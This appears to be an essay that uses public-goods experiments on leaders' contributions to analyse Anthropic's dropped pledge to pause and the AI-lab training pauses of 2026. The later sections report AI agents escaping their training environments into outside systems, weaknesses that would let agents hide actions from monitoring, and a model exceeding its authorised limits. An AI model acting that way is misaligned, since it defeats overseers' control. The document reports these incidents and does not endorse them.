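| Virginia and Texas | 6, 0.2 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 22.7 |

Leaders earned less than followers in every row. Compared with players in groups without a leader, they earned more in four rows and less in six, although the difference was tiny at Magdeburg and in the first Jena experiment. This is less favourable to leaders than Eichenseer's "usually", but he considered a wider range of games, including ones with rewards, punishments and rotating leaders. Many of these comparisons have only 8 to 20 groups per side, so chance could account for a difference of a token or two.

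In four of the five experiments with four players, leaders earned about the same amount, between 24.4 and 24.6 tokens. Players without a leader earned from 24.2 to 26.8. Whether leading appeared to reduce earnings therefore depended mainly on how much the comparison groups earned.

The pooled data may also count some comparison groups twice. Both Jena experiments list 14 no-leader groups with the same average contribution and spread, and Rivas and Sutter reused data from Güth and colleagues. Any double counting affects comparisons with the no-leader game, but not those between leaders and their own followers.

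### Did it pay to keep giving?

A leader deciding whether to give up needs to know what followers would do if the leader gave less. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate response slopes between 0.68 and 0.71, depending on which other differences they account for. Their simplest estimate, converted to 20 tokens, is

follower's contribution = 1.8 + 0.68 × leader's contribution

In the usual four-player game, when a leader gives all 20 tokens, each follower gives 15.3 and the leader earns 26.4. When a leader gives nothing, each follower still gives 1.8 and the leader earns 22.1. Giving everything therefore earns the leader about 4 tokens more, as we would expect when the slope is above the break-even value of 0.5.

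The slope is lower in larger groups. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply a slope of about 0.75 with three players, 0.68 with four and 0.54 with six. In six-player groups, leaders in Hamburg needed a slope of only 0.20 to break even, but those in Virginia and Texas needed 0.80 because each token returned so little. By this estimate, the American leaders lost money on every token they gave. They still gave an average of 86% of their tokens over 20 rounds, so not many of them can have quit early.

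These slopes are correlations and may overstate the leader's influence. Experimenters picked the leaders at random, but the leaders decided how much to give. After the first round, a leader may give more because the followers were generous, which makes followers look more responsive than they are. The Erfurt estimates implied that followers added only about 0.34 tokens in the same round for each extra token from the leader, and more in later rounds if the leader kept giving the extra token. If the true slope in the pooled games were below 0.5, leaders would save money by no longer giving.

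### The test of withdrawal

If being undercut drives leaders to give up, we might expect their contributions to fall faster than those of their followers. Eisenkopf and Kölpin tested this with a regression that can be written as

contribution = a + b × leader + c × round + d × leader × round

Here "leader" is 1 for a leader and 0 for a follower. Followers' contributions change by c each round and leaders' by c + d, so a negative d means leaders cut back faster than followers. The researchers estimated the equation three times, and the table gives the results in percentage points of the starting tokens. One point equals 0.2 tokens when players start with 20.

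| What the estimate accounts for | Leaders' extra giving at the start (b) | Followers' change per round (c) | Leaders' additional change per round (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 9.7 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Group size, return and other features of the game | 11 | −0.7 | 0.03 |
| These features and other differences between studies | 10.4 | −0.7 | 0.08 |

None of the figures in the last column differs significantly from zero, and two of the three have the opposite sign from what we would expect if leaders cut back faster. Leaders' and followers' contributions fell together, and out of 20 tokens, leaders kept giving about 2 more than followers did.

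These estimates are fairly precise, so the lack of a significant result is unlikely to hide a large effect. The estimate that most favours withdrawal is −0.08, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.25. At the extreme end of that range, leaders would cut back by an extra 0.33 percentage points per round, or about 0.6 tokens out of 20 over the nine steps from round one to round ten. Eisenkopf and Kölpin got similar results without the three studies that had no comparison groups. They also repeated their analyses leaving out one study at a time, and report no case where this changed the result.

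The general decline is much smaller in the first row than in the other two, probably because the experiments differ in length. Only the longer experiments have rounds 11 to 20, and contributions in those experiments were higher to begin with. Contributions in late rounds therefore look higher than they would if every experiment had run equally long.

### Could followers simply be copying leaders who withdraw?

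In the earlier example, followers copied a withdrawing leader and both contributions halved, which hid the withdrawal. But Eisenkopf and Kölpin's test measures the fall in percentage points, and by that measure the leader's contribution fell further, by 8 tokens compared with the followers' 6. Pure copying would therefore still show up in the test, because the gap between leader and followers would shrink.

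Suppose followers' contributions fell only because leaders' did. If leaders cut back by 0.65 points per round and followers respond with the pooled slope of 0.7, followers should cut back by about 0.45 points per round, making the additional change among leaders about −0.2. The two adjusted estimates, 0.03 and 0.08, are roughly two standard errors above that, so followers seem to have had their own reasons for cutting back as well. The unadjusted estimate can't distinguish between the two explanations. Since the slope may be too high, the adjusted estimates are only modest evidence against pure copying.

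The no-leader game provides a second check, because nobody in it has a leader to copy. In the adjusted estimates, contributions fell more slowly with a leader, by about 0.7 points per round compared with 1.2 without one. From round one to round ten, that is a drop of 1.3 tokens out of 20 with a leader and 2.2 without one.

This advantage depends on one study. The experiment by Eisenkopf and Walter contributed 80 of the 369 groups, and its groups with a leader gave 50% of their tokens, compared with 24% in groups without one. When Eisenkopf and Kölpin left it out, the difference in decline still favoured groups with a leader, but it shrank from 0.5 points per round to between 0.2 and 0.3 and was no longer significant. The remaining studies therefore give no sign that contributions fall faster with a leader, but they don't establish that leaders slow the decline.

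### What a shared decline can hide

Some leaders could have quit altogether even though leaders' and followers' average contributions fell in parallel. Leaders' average contribution fell by about 6 percentage points between the first and tenth rounds. It would have fallen by the same amount if 10 leaders in every 100 had gone from contributing 60% of their tokens to nothing and the other 90 hadn't changed. Leaders' average contributions also varied widely across groups, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so the overall average is a poor guide to what any particular leader did.

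Leaders could also be withdrawing without cutting back faster than their followers. A leader might be willing to give at most 2 tokens more than the followers. The followers learn that they earn more by keeping tokens, and give half a token less each round, so the leader cuts back by half a token too. Every one of the leader's cuts is a response to the followers, but the test doesn't detect this because both contributions fall at the same rate. The test is good at detecting leaders who refuse to stay ahead of their followers, but it can't detect leaders who accept a fixed gap and cut back to keep it from widening.

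Another weakness is that many leaders in the pool had followers who gave almost as much as they did. About a third of all leader decisions come from two Hamburg experiments with groups of three, where followers gave 93% or 94% of what the leader gave. The average leader there was less than one token out of 20 behind the followers. At the other extreme, leaders in the Norwegian experiment kept 85% of their tokens out of the harmful project, and followers only 25%. If leaders cut back only when followers fall far short, averaging over all these groups would dilute the effect.

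A better test, suggested earlier, would compare leaders who gave the same amount but whose followers fell short by different amounts. With nearly 3,700 leader decisions, the pool is much better suited to this comparison than the Erfurt data alone, but the article doesn't report one. Yu and Kocher came closest when they found that volunteers in Munich were less likely to lead again after a poor response.

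Several of the experiments that have appeared since the 2020 search can't settle whether leaders cut back faster than followers, because none of them has a permanent, randomly chosen leader whose contributions can be compared with those of the same followers over time. Anwar and Georgalos had players contribute one after another, the Honduran villagers played without a leader, and Bruttel and colleagues studied leaders who emerged within the group.

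### When should a leader keep giving?

Eisenkopf and Kölpin expected leaders to persist. They explain why using the model introduced earlier, in which α measures how much people dislike being behind. Each player gives either everything or nothing. Conditional cooperators also dislike being ahead, and β measures how much, while free riders don't mind it. Players know the share x of free riders in the population but not who they are.

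A leader whose example decides what the conditional cooperators do will give if

x < (qN − 1) / (α + q(N − 1))

The conditional cooperators will follow a leader who has given if

x < (N − 1)/(N − 2) × (q + β − 1) / (α + β)

With four players, a return of 0.4, α = 1 and β = 0.9, the leader is willing to give as long as free riders make up less than 27% of the population. Conditional cooperators follow as long as that share is below 24%. Without a leader, they would contribute only if it were below 16%.

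Now suppose the share is 20%. In the no-leader game, nobody gives and everyone earns 20 tokens. A leader who gives all 20 can expect 80% of the followers to do the same, and earns 27.2 on average. The others will be 4 tokens ahead on average, which feels as bad to this leader as losing 4 tokens. That leaves the equivalent of 23.2, which is still better than 20, so the leader gives. This holds however the leader feels about being ahead, even if free riding would cause no guilt.

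If the share of free riders rises to 25%, the leader is still willing to give, but the conditional cooperators no longer follow. The leader then gives nothing because the example would have no effect. In this version of the game, the followers' limit is lower than the leader's unless β is close to 1. Cooperation therefore usually breaks down because followers stop responding, before resentment would make the leader stop.

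The model covers a single round, and its prediction changes if leaders learn whether their followers are free riders. If a leader discovers that one of the three is, giving still earns 24 tokens but leaves the leader an average of 6.7 tokens behind the others, and the leader would rather stop. Eisenkopf and Kölpin assume that α is greater than 1 − q, or 0.6 in this game, and any leader who dislikes being behind that much will stop giving after learning of even one free rider. When 20% of people are free riders, 49% of leaders have at least one among their three followers. If all leaders learned whether they had one after a few rounds, about half would stop giving.

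The pooled data show no such collapse. Leaders' contributions fell by about 6 points over ten rounds, not by half. Most leaders probably either dislike being behind less than the model assumes or expect that a follower who gave nothing may give later. Followers don't fit the model either, since many give something but less than the leader, and few give all or nothing. Eisenkopf and Kölpin are right that persistent leaders fit the general idea that people keep giving while they benefit from it, but the data give less support to this particular account of how much leaders resent free riders.

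### Leaders who hold back from the start

People who dislike being undercut may never set a good example. *The first follower effect in a public good game* (Cartwright, Lovett and Stepanova, 2017) reports evidence of this from the University of Kent. Students played 20 rounds in groups of five, with 5 tokens each per round and a return of 0.4. The groups stayed together, but the computer drew a new order of play every round.

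In the ordinary leader game, leaders who gave all 5 tokens earned 7.6% more on average than those who gave nothing. Leaders still gave nothing in 37 of 100 cases, and gave everything in 43. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that some leaders underestimated how much followers would respond, while others saw the opportunity but did not want to make a "lone sacrifice".

The amounts involved make the second explanation plausible. Leaders earned 5.75 tokens on average, so a 7.6% gain is worth about 0.4 tokens. Followers gave roughly half of what the leader gave, so a leader who gave all 5 tokens would end up about 2.4 tokens behind them. Leaders would refuse to fall that far behind for a gain of 0.4 tokens, even if they disliked being one token behind only a fifth as much as losing a token.

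Cartwright and colleagues then changed the game so that one player, the "first follower", responded to the leader before the other three decided. The first follower gave 83% of what the leader had given, while later followers gave about 60%. Leaders gave nothing in only 11% of cases and everything in 52%, even though the financial reward for leading was smaller than before. Those who gave everything earned only 4% more than those who gave nothing. Money alone doesn't easily explain why leaders gave so much, and the results fit the idea that people are more willing to lead when somebody is likely to join them.

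The sample was very small, with five groups in the ordinary leader game and eight in the version with a first follower. Leaders gave 3.66 tokens on average with a first follower and 2.71 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). The 7.6% is also a correlation, and some leaders may have both given more and earned more because the other members of their group were generous.

These leaders also did not withdraw in the sense used for Erfurt. Total contributions in the ordinary leader game were low from the start but stayed steady for 20 rounds, while they fell in the other three versions that Cartwright and colleagues tested. Fear of earning less than others seems to have kept some people from ever leading well, and testing only for a decline would not detect them.

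### Why Erfurt looks different

As in Gächter and Renner's findings, leaders in the pooled data earned less than their followers and cut back over the rounds. The disagreement is only over whether leaders cut back because they had been the sucker. Followers cut back too, so the decline gives that explanation no particular support.

Compared with the pooled data, contributions at Erfurt fell unusually fast in groups with a leader and at a fairly typical rate in groups without one. In the rough calculation given earlier, Erfurt contributions fell by 3.2 tokens between the first round and the average of the remaining nine in groups with a leader, and by 1.3 in groups without one. The pooled trends imply drops of about 0.7 tokens with a leader and 1.2 without one over the same span.

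Only 12 of the 248 groups with a leader, and about 3% of the leader decisions, came from Erfurt, so leaders there could have cut back sharply without visibly affecting the pooled estimate. Something about that experiment may have made leaders react more strongly when followers gave less than they did. For example, leaders were paid to predict what their followers would give, which could have drawn their attention to the shortfall. But with only 12 groups, a few leaders quitting early would be enough to produce the same decline, and that seems more likely.

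## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026: was it a leader's withdrawal?

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever other companies did. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the overall risk depends on all developers. This counts as a leader's withdrawal, in the sense used for the experiments, only if Anthropic lost something by holding back, its rivals held back less, and Anthropic reduced its restraint because of that. The evidence fits better with Anthropic expecting its rivals to undercut it than with their having already done so.

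### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic made the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic restated this as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

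Anthropic specified the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. So it had promised to pause without deciding what safeguards would be adequate for the most dangerous models.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before 2026. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it widened the group of malicious insiders that those safeguards did not have to stop. It also added new danger thresholds during this period and kept the pledge to pause. Anthropic gave technical reasons for the changes and did not mention competitors, so the changes are poor evidence of a leader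 reacting to followers.

The pledge was also more conditional than it sounded. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the 2026 change in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. The pledge was closer to the offer of a conditional cooperator who goes first but reserves the right to stop.

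### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. Of the second list it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what it will do depending on its competitors:

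| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
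| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards. Such a competitor would undercut a company that paused, and Anthropic no longer promises to delay when it faces one.

Where the second row applies, Anthropic has promised to do at least as much as its competitors, whereas most conditional cooperators in the laboratory give a little less than the others. But the condition is hard to meet because it depends on the least careful competitor, not the average one. If three competitors each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all three had them would be only 51%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they did.

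The first two rows also apply only to models far beyond those of early 2026. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, revises this definition to cover a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Steady progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. The old pledge, by contrast, could have taken effect at any level.

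In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If it defends going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments.

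Anthropic has acted on these duties. It published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it was almost three months early in meeting one goal, an automated method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. These duties help outsiders notice that Anthropic is taking a risk, but they don't oblige it to stop.

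Later versions restored some of the language about pausing. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in version 3.4 it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. These statements show willingness but do not restore the commitment, because a company is free to pause without a policy.

### Had the pledge cost Anthropic anything?

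A leader in a laboratory experiment pays as soon as they contribute their tokens, but a company that promises to pause pays nothing until it has to keep the promise. The promise's expected cost still rises as a pause becomes more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would cost a company $1 billion. If there is a 2% chance of having to pause in the coming year, the expected cost is $20 million. If the chance rises to 40%, the same promise has an expected cost of $400 million.

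In the post announcing version 3.0, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic assesses what the old policy achieved. It lists better safeguards, mainly filters that block questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, but no pause. Anthropic writes that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". Anthropic therefore made a real contribution, but through safeguards rather than by losing time to rivals. Version 3.0 keeps that contribution, since Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections whatever others do.

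The pause itself was becoming more likely, though. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It also expected the safeguards for higher levels to be far harder to provide. The announcement of version 3.0 cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

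A leader can have good reason to stop when costs rise, even if the followers behave as before. If the leader's net cost per token in the usual four-player game rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the break-even slope would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The pooled response slope is about 0.7, so leading would have been profitable before the rise but would lose money after it.

Restraint can also benefit a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic, which he heads, because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a leader gains both staff and a response from followers. His evidence is anecdotal and concerns practices in general, not the pledge, so it can't show whether Anthropic gained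 or lost by promising to pause.

### Had rivals done less?

Anthropic says rivals responded to its policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted what it calls "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of the 2023 announcement, and some companies later built bioweapons filters similar to Anthropic's. If we count only published frameworks, Anthropic's main rivals matched it almost fully.

But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a model, and Anthropic does not claim that either company promised to pause. A fair matching rate would be based on what each company had agreed to give up and under what conditions. Companies with similar frameworks could differ greatly in this, just as two players who both contribute may give very different amounts.

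Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a future risk. It writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", which is strong evidence against a withdrawal in the strict sense. A company that wanted an excuse for breaking a promise could have blamed its rivals, but Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet exploited a pause. Anthropic's statement does not settle whether rivals had weaker safeguards in other respects.

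Anthropic does describe being undercut in one area, its biological filters. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei writes that the filters also block many harmless questions. He adds that biologists joke about how restrictive they are, and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones. This comes close to the leader's curse, because Anthropic loses customers over a safeguard while less strict companies gain them. But Amodei says Anthropic intends to keep the filters. If his account is accurate, Anthropic kept the safeguard that rivals were exploiting, even though it dropped its pledge to pause, which no rival had yet been able to exploit.

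That is the opposite of what the withdrawal story predicts, but it rests on the word of a chief executive who was defending his company's record and gives no figures for the lost business. Anthropic might also keep the filters partly out of self-interest, since a biological attack carried out with Claude would be ruinous for the company.

### Expectations, politics and doubts about measurement

The closest parallel in the experiments is the players in Lyon who were less willing to lead when they expected little of their partners. Anthropic made a similar argument about pausing alone. It may also have been right to expect little of others, because a company that waits for proof could lose its position before it can react.

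Anthropic also had a political reason for the change. It had hoped that when models reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act too. The pledge was meant to lead to rules for everyone, so Anthropic didn't expect to carry the burden alone for long. By 2026 it judged that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little headway at the US federal level. A defender of the change, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, argues that the original plan depended heavily on regulation, which had become "extremely unlikely".

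The political explanation is somewhat persuasive, but the failure was not complete. California, New York and the European Union had started to require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy. But as Anthropic describes them, these rules concern assessing and disclosing risk, so they would not assure a company that its rivals would stop if it stopped.

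Anthropic also found that it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. By early 2026 the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are released before such trials end.

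This kind of doubt alone doesn't explain why a company would promise less. In unclear cases, Anthropic had introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution, so uncertainty had made it more careful. It could have rewritten the thresholds and kept the promise to pause. Anthropic argues that evidence too weak to prove danger couldn't persuade others to act either. The measurement problem therefore mattered largely because it reduced the response Anthropic could expect from others.

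The pledge may also have been a mistake from the start. If a lone pause makes the world less safe by leaving AI development to careless companies, that was as true in 2023 as in 2026. The promise was reasonable in 2023 only if Anthropic expected rivals or laws to catch up before it had to pause, or expected to use its right to revise the pledge. On this reading, Anthropic was correcting its own error and was not driven out by others.

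### Commercial pressure

Many outsiders saw a simpler reason. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) connects the change with an intensifying global race. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, listed the end of the pledge alongside deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. A pause would be very expensive for a company with such commitments. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei calls the deals and spending ordinary business and defends the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

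The timing fits commercial pressure and the official explanation equally well, since Anthropic gave up the promise when it was becoming more likely to have to keep it. Under both explanations, pausing alone would hurt Anthropic, but they differ over whether the company was protecting its income or its ability to make AI safer. Since Anthropic believes it can do more for safety as a leading company, either aim would usually lead it to the same decision.

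One way to separate them is to look for restraint that Anthropic kept even though it cost money, such as the biological filters. A company concerned only with income would probably have loosened the filters once customers complained, unless it feared the damage from misuse more than the lost income. Commercial pressure probably played a part in the decision about the pledge, but nothing in these documents shows that it was the main reason.

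### Did Anthropic hold back less afterwards?

Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company had technically reserved the right to change its policy, but calls the change "quite the gut punch" and the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. He also notes that commitments are only one way to improve safety. In the LessWrong discussion of that piece, a commenter quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that he never believed in the policy and had been right to call it empty. The commenter asks where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

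Another critic on LessWrong argues that the pledge was weak because a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, so the policy never made clear when the company would stop. If that is right, Anthropic had little to withdraw. Calling the whole policy "empty" still goes too far, because it did lead Anthropic to build safeguards. The word fits the promise to pause better, since Anthropic never had to show that it would keep that promise.

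Anthropic's next actions are better evidence than its pledge. Amodei writes that the company first had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026, the same month it dropped the pledge. It offered them only to a limited group of partners, who used them to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. It did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against misuse by hackers. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing this. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, also reports a four-month delay.

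In the experiments' terms, Anthropic kept giving just after it had stopped promising to. Its restraint even seems to have increased, if the earlier pledge never led to a comparable delay. But Anthropic chose which of its decisions to publicise, and it may have made some of them for other reasons. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic lost something by the decisions on Amodei's list, but thinks that circumstances forced several of them. Anthropic also had a lead when it delayed Mythos, so it gave up less than it would have with a rival close behind.

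The Mythos delay also doesn't show what the old pledge would have required. Suppose Anthropic would have held a model back for eight months under the old policy but waited four under the new one. Observers would see the company making a sacrifice, even though the delay was half as long as it would have been. To measure that difference, we would need to know what the safeguards for higher levels would have been, and Anthropic never defined them.

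Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, although he considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find this out. Stopping would again depend on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, as the critic on LessWrong says it always did. A rival deciding whether to hold back can rely less on a statement like Amodei's than on a rule with a fixed trigger.

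The same leaders chose restraint again later in the year. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer. In November it delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News, 2026). Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks when it announced that delay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news.

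## The pauses of 2026: which rivals followed, and for how long

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta held back in 2026. Between July and October, OpenAI twice halted part of its training and held back two models, and Meta delayed one. Most of these pauses came after AI agents escaped the closed environments where a company was training or testing them, in some cases into other organisations' computers. So the companies were largely fixing their own security, and there is little sign that any paused because a rival had. The clearest case of one company following another was in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic did this first, and OpenAI promised to match it but took longer and gave its evaluators less access.

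Rivals can respond to restraint in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can endorse it, promise to match it, or actually match it. Rivals give up almost nothing by endorsing restraint, and only actually matching it corresponds to a follower's contribution in the experiments.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in August

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that run restarted on 28 August, while the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

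OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products during its pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't say how much training it lost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the lost training time.

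The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If its total computing power is fixed, the monitored work gets 100 of every 120 units, or about 17% less than before. Over a year, that equals losing about two months of this work, four times as long as the pause. The actual loss is probably smaller, because OpenAI already did some monitoring and the 20% applies only to running the models, not to the rest of training.

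OpenAI had also begun to slow down Astra, a new model that it thought might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this on 7 August and suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing a model over cyber risks, though Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause had been broader. Astra had no part in the July incident, so OpenAI was responding to what the model might do. On 1 September OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, though at first only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities.

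Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been copying OpenAI, even though the two companies paused at around the same time. If Anthropic's pause had already lasted several weeks, it probably began before OpenAI announced its own on 18 August. Both companies had also recently discovered that their agents had broken into outside systems, which gave each a reason to pause regardless of what the other did.

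### OpenAI stops again

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, 23 days after it restarted its largest run. It ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and blocked internet access. It says it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

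The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, earlier in the year, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

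OpenAI gave safety reasons for both restarts. In its September post, it said it restarted the largest run after introducing new safety and security requirements, and didn't mention rivals. Press reports of the October restart also give only security reasons. This is weak evidence that competition played no part, because a company that hurried back to keep up with rivals would have little reason to admit it. Anthropic's reasons for ending its summer pause are less clear.

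Rivals also had little chance to match these pauses day for day. OpenAI announced the August pause when the two weeks were apparently over, and disclosed the October restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that stopped with OpenAI on 20 September and waited for news of the restart would have paused for 33 days, three times as long as OpenAI did.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The reason was again a problem with OpenAI's own model, and it is unclear what happened to the release afterwards.

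### What competitors did meanwhile

In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The delay was similar to what OpenAI did, but its length is unclear, so it is hard to say how much Meta gave up.

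Other companies kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, five days after news that OpenAI was slowing Astra, as 9to5Mac reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, and restricted access to it at first. 9to5Google covered the announcement in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

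These dates show that OpenAI's pauses did not stop its rivals from releasing new models. We can't tell from them whether the rivals were training at full speed, because a company usually finishes most of a model's training before announcing it and can slow its training without telling anyone. There is also no good measure of how many customers, if any, OpenAI lost to these models because it paused.

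### Anthropic lets evaluators in

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. He proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training. Amodei added that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing to this step now", in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026).

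A company can admit evaluators and still train as fast as before, but Amodei argues that their presence would let outsiders verify any promise to slow down. Evaluators inside OpenAI, for instance, could have told others when training resumed in October, if their terms had allowed it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a CNBC report. He made a matching promise that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories. They promised less than Altman had, because the accord allowed a company to work with an independent evaluator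 without treating the evaluator like an employee.

Anthropic kept its promise 33 days after making it. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

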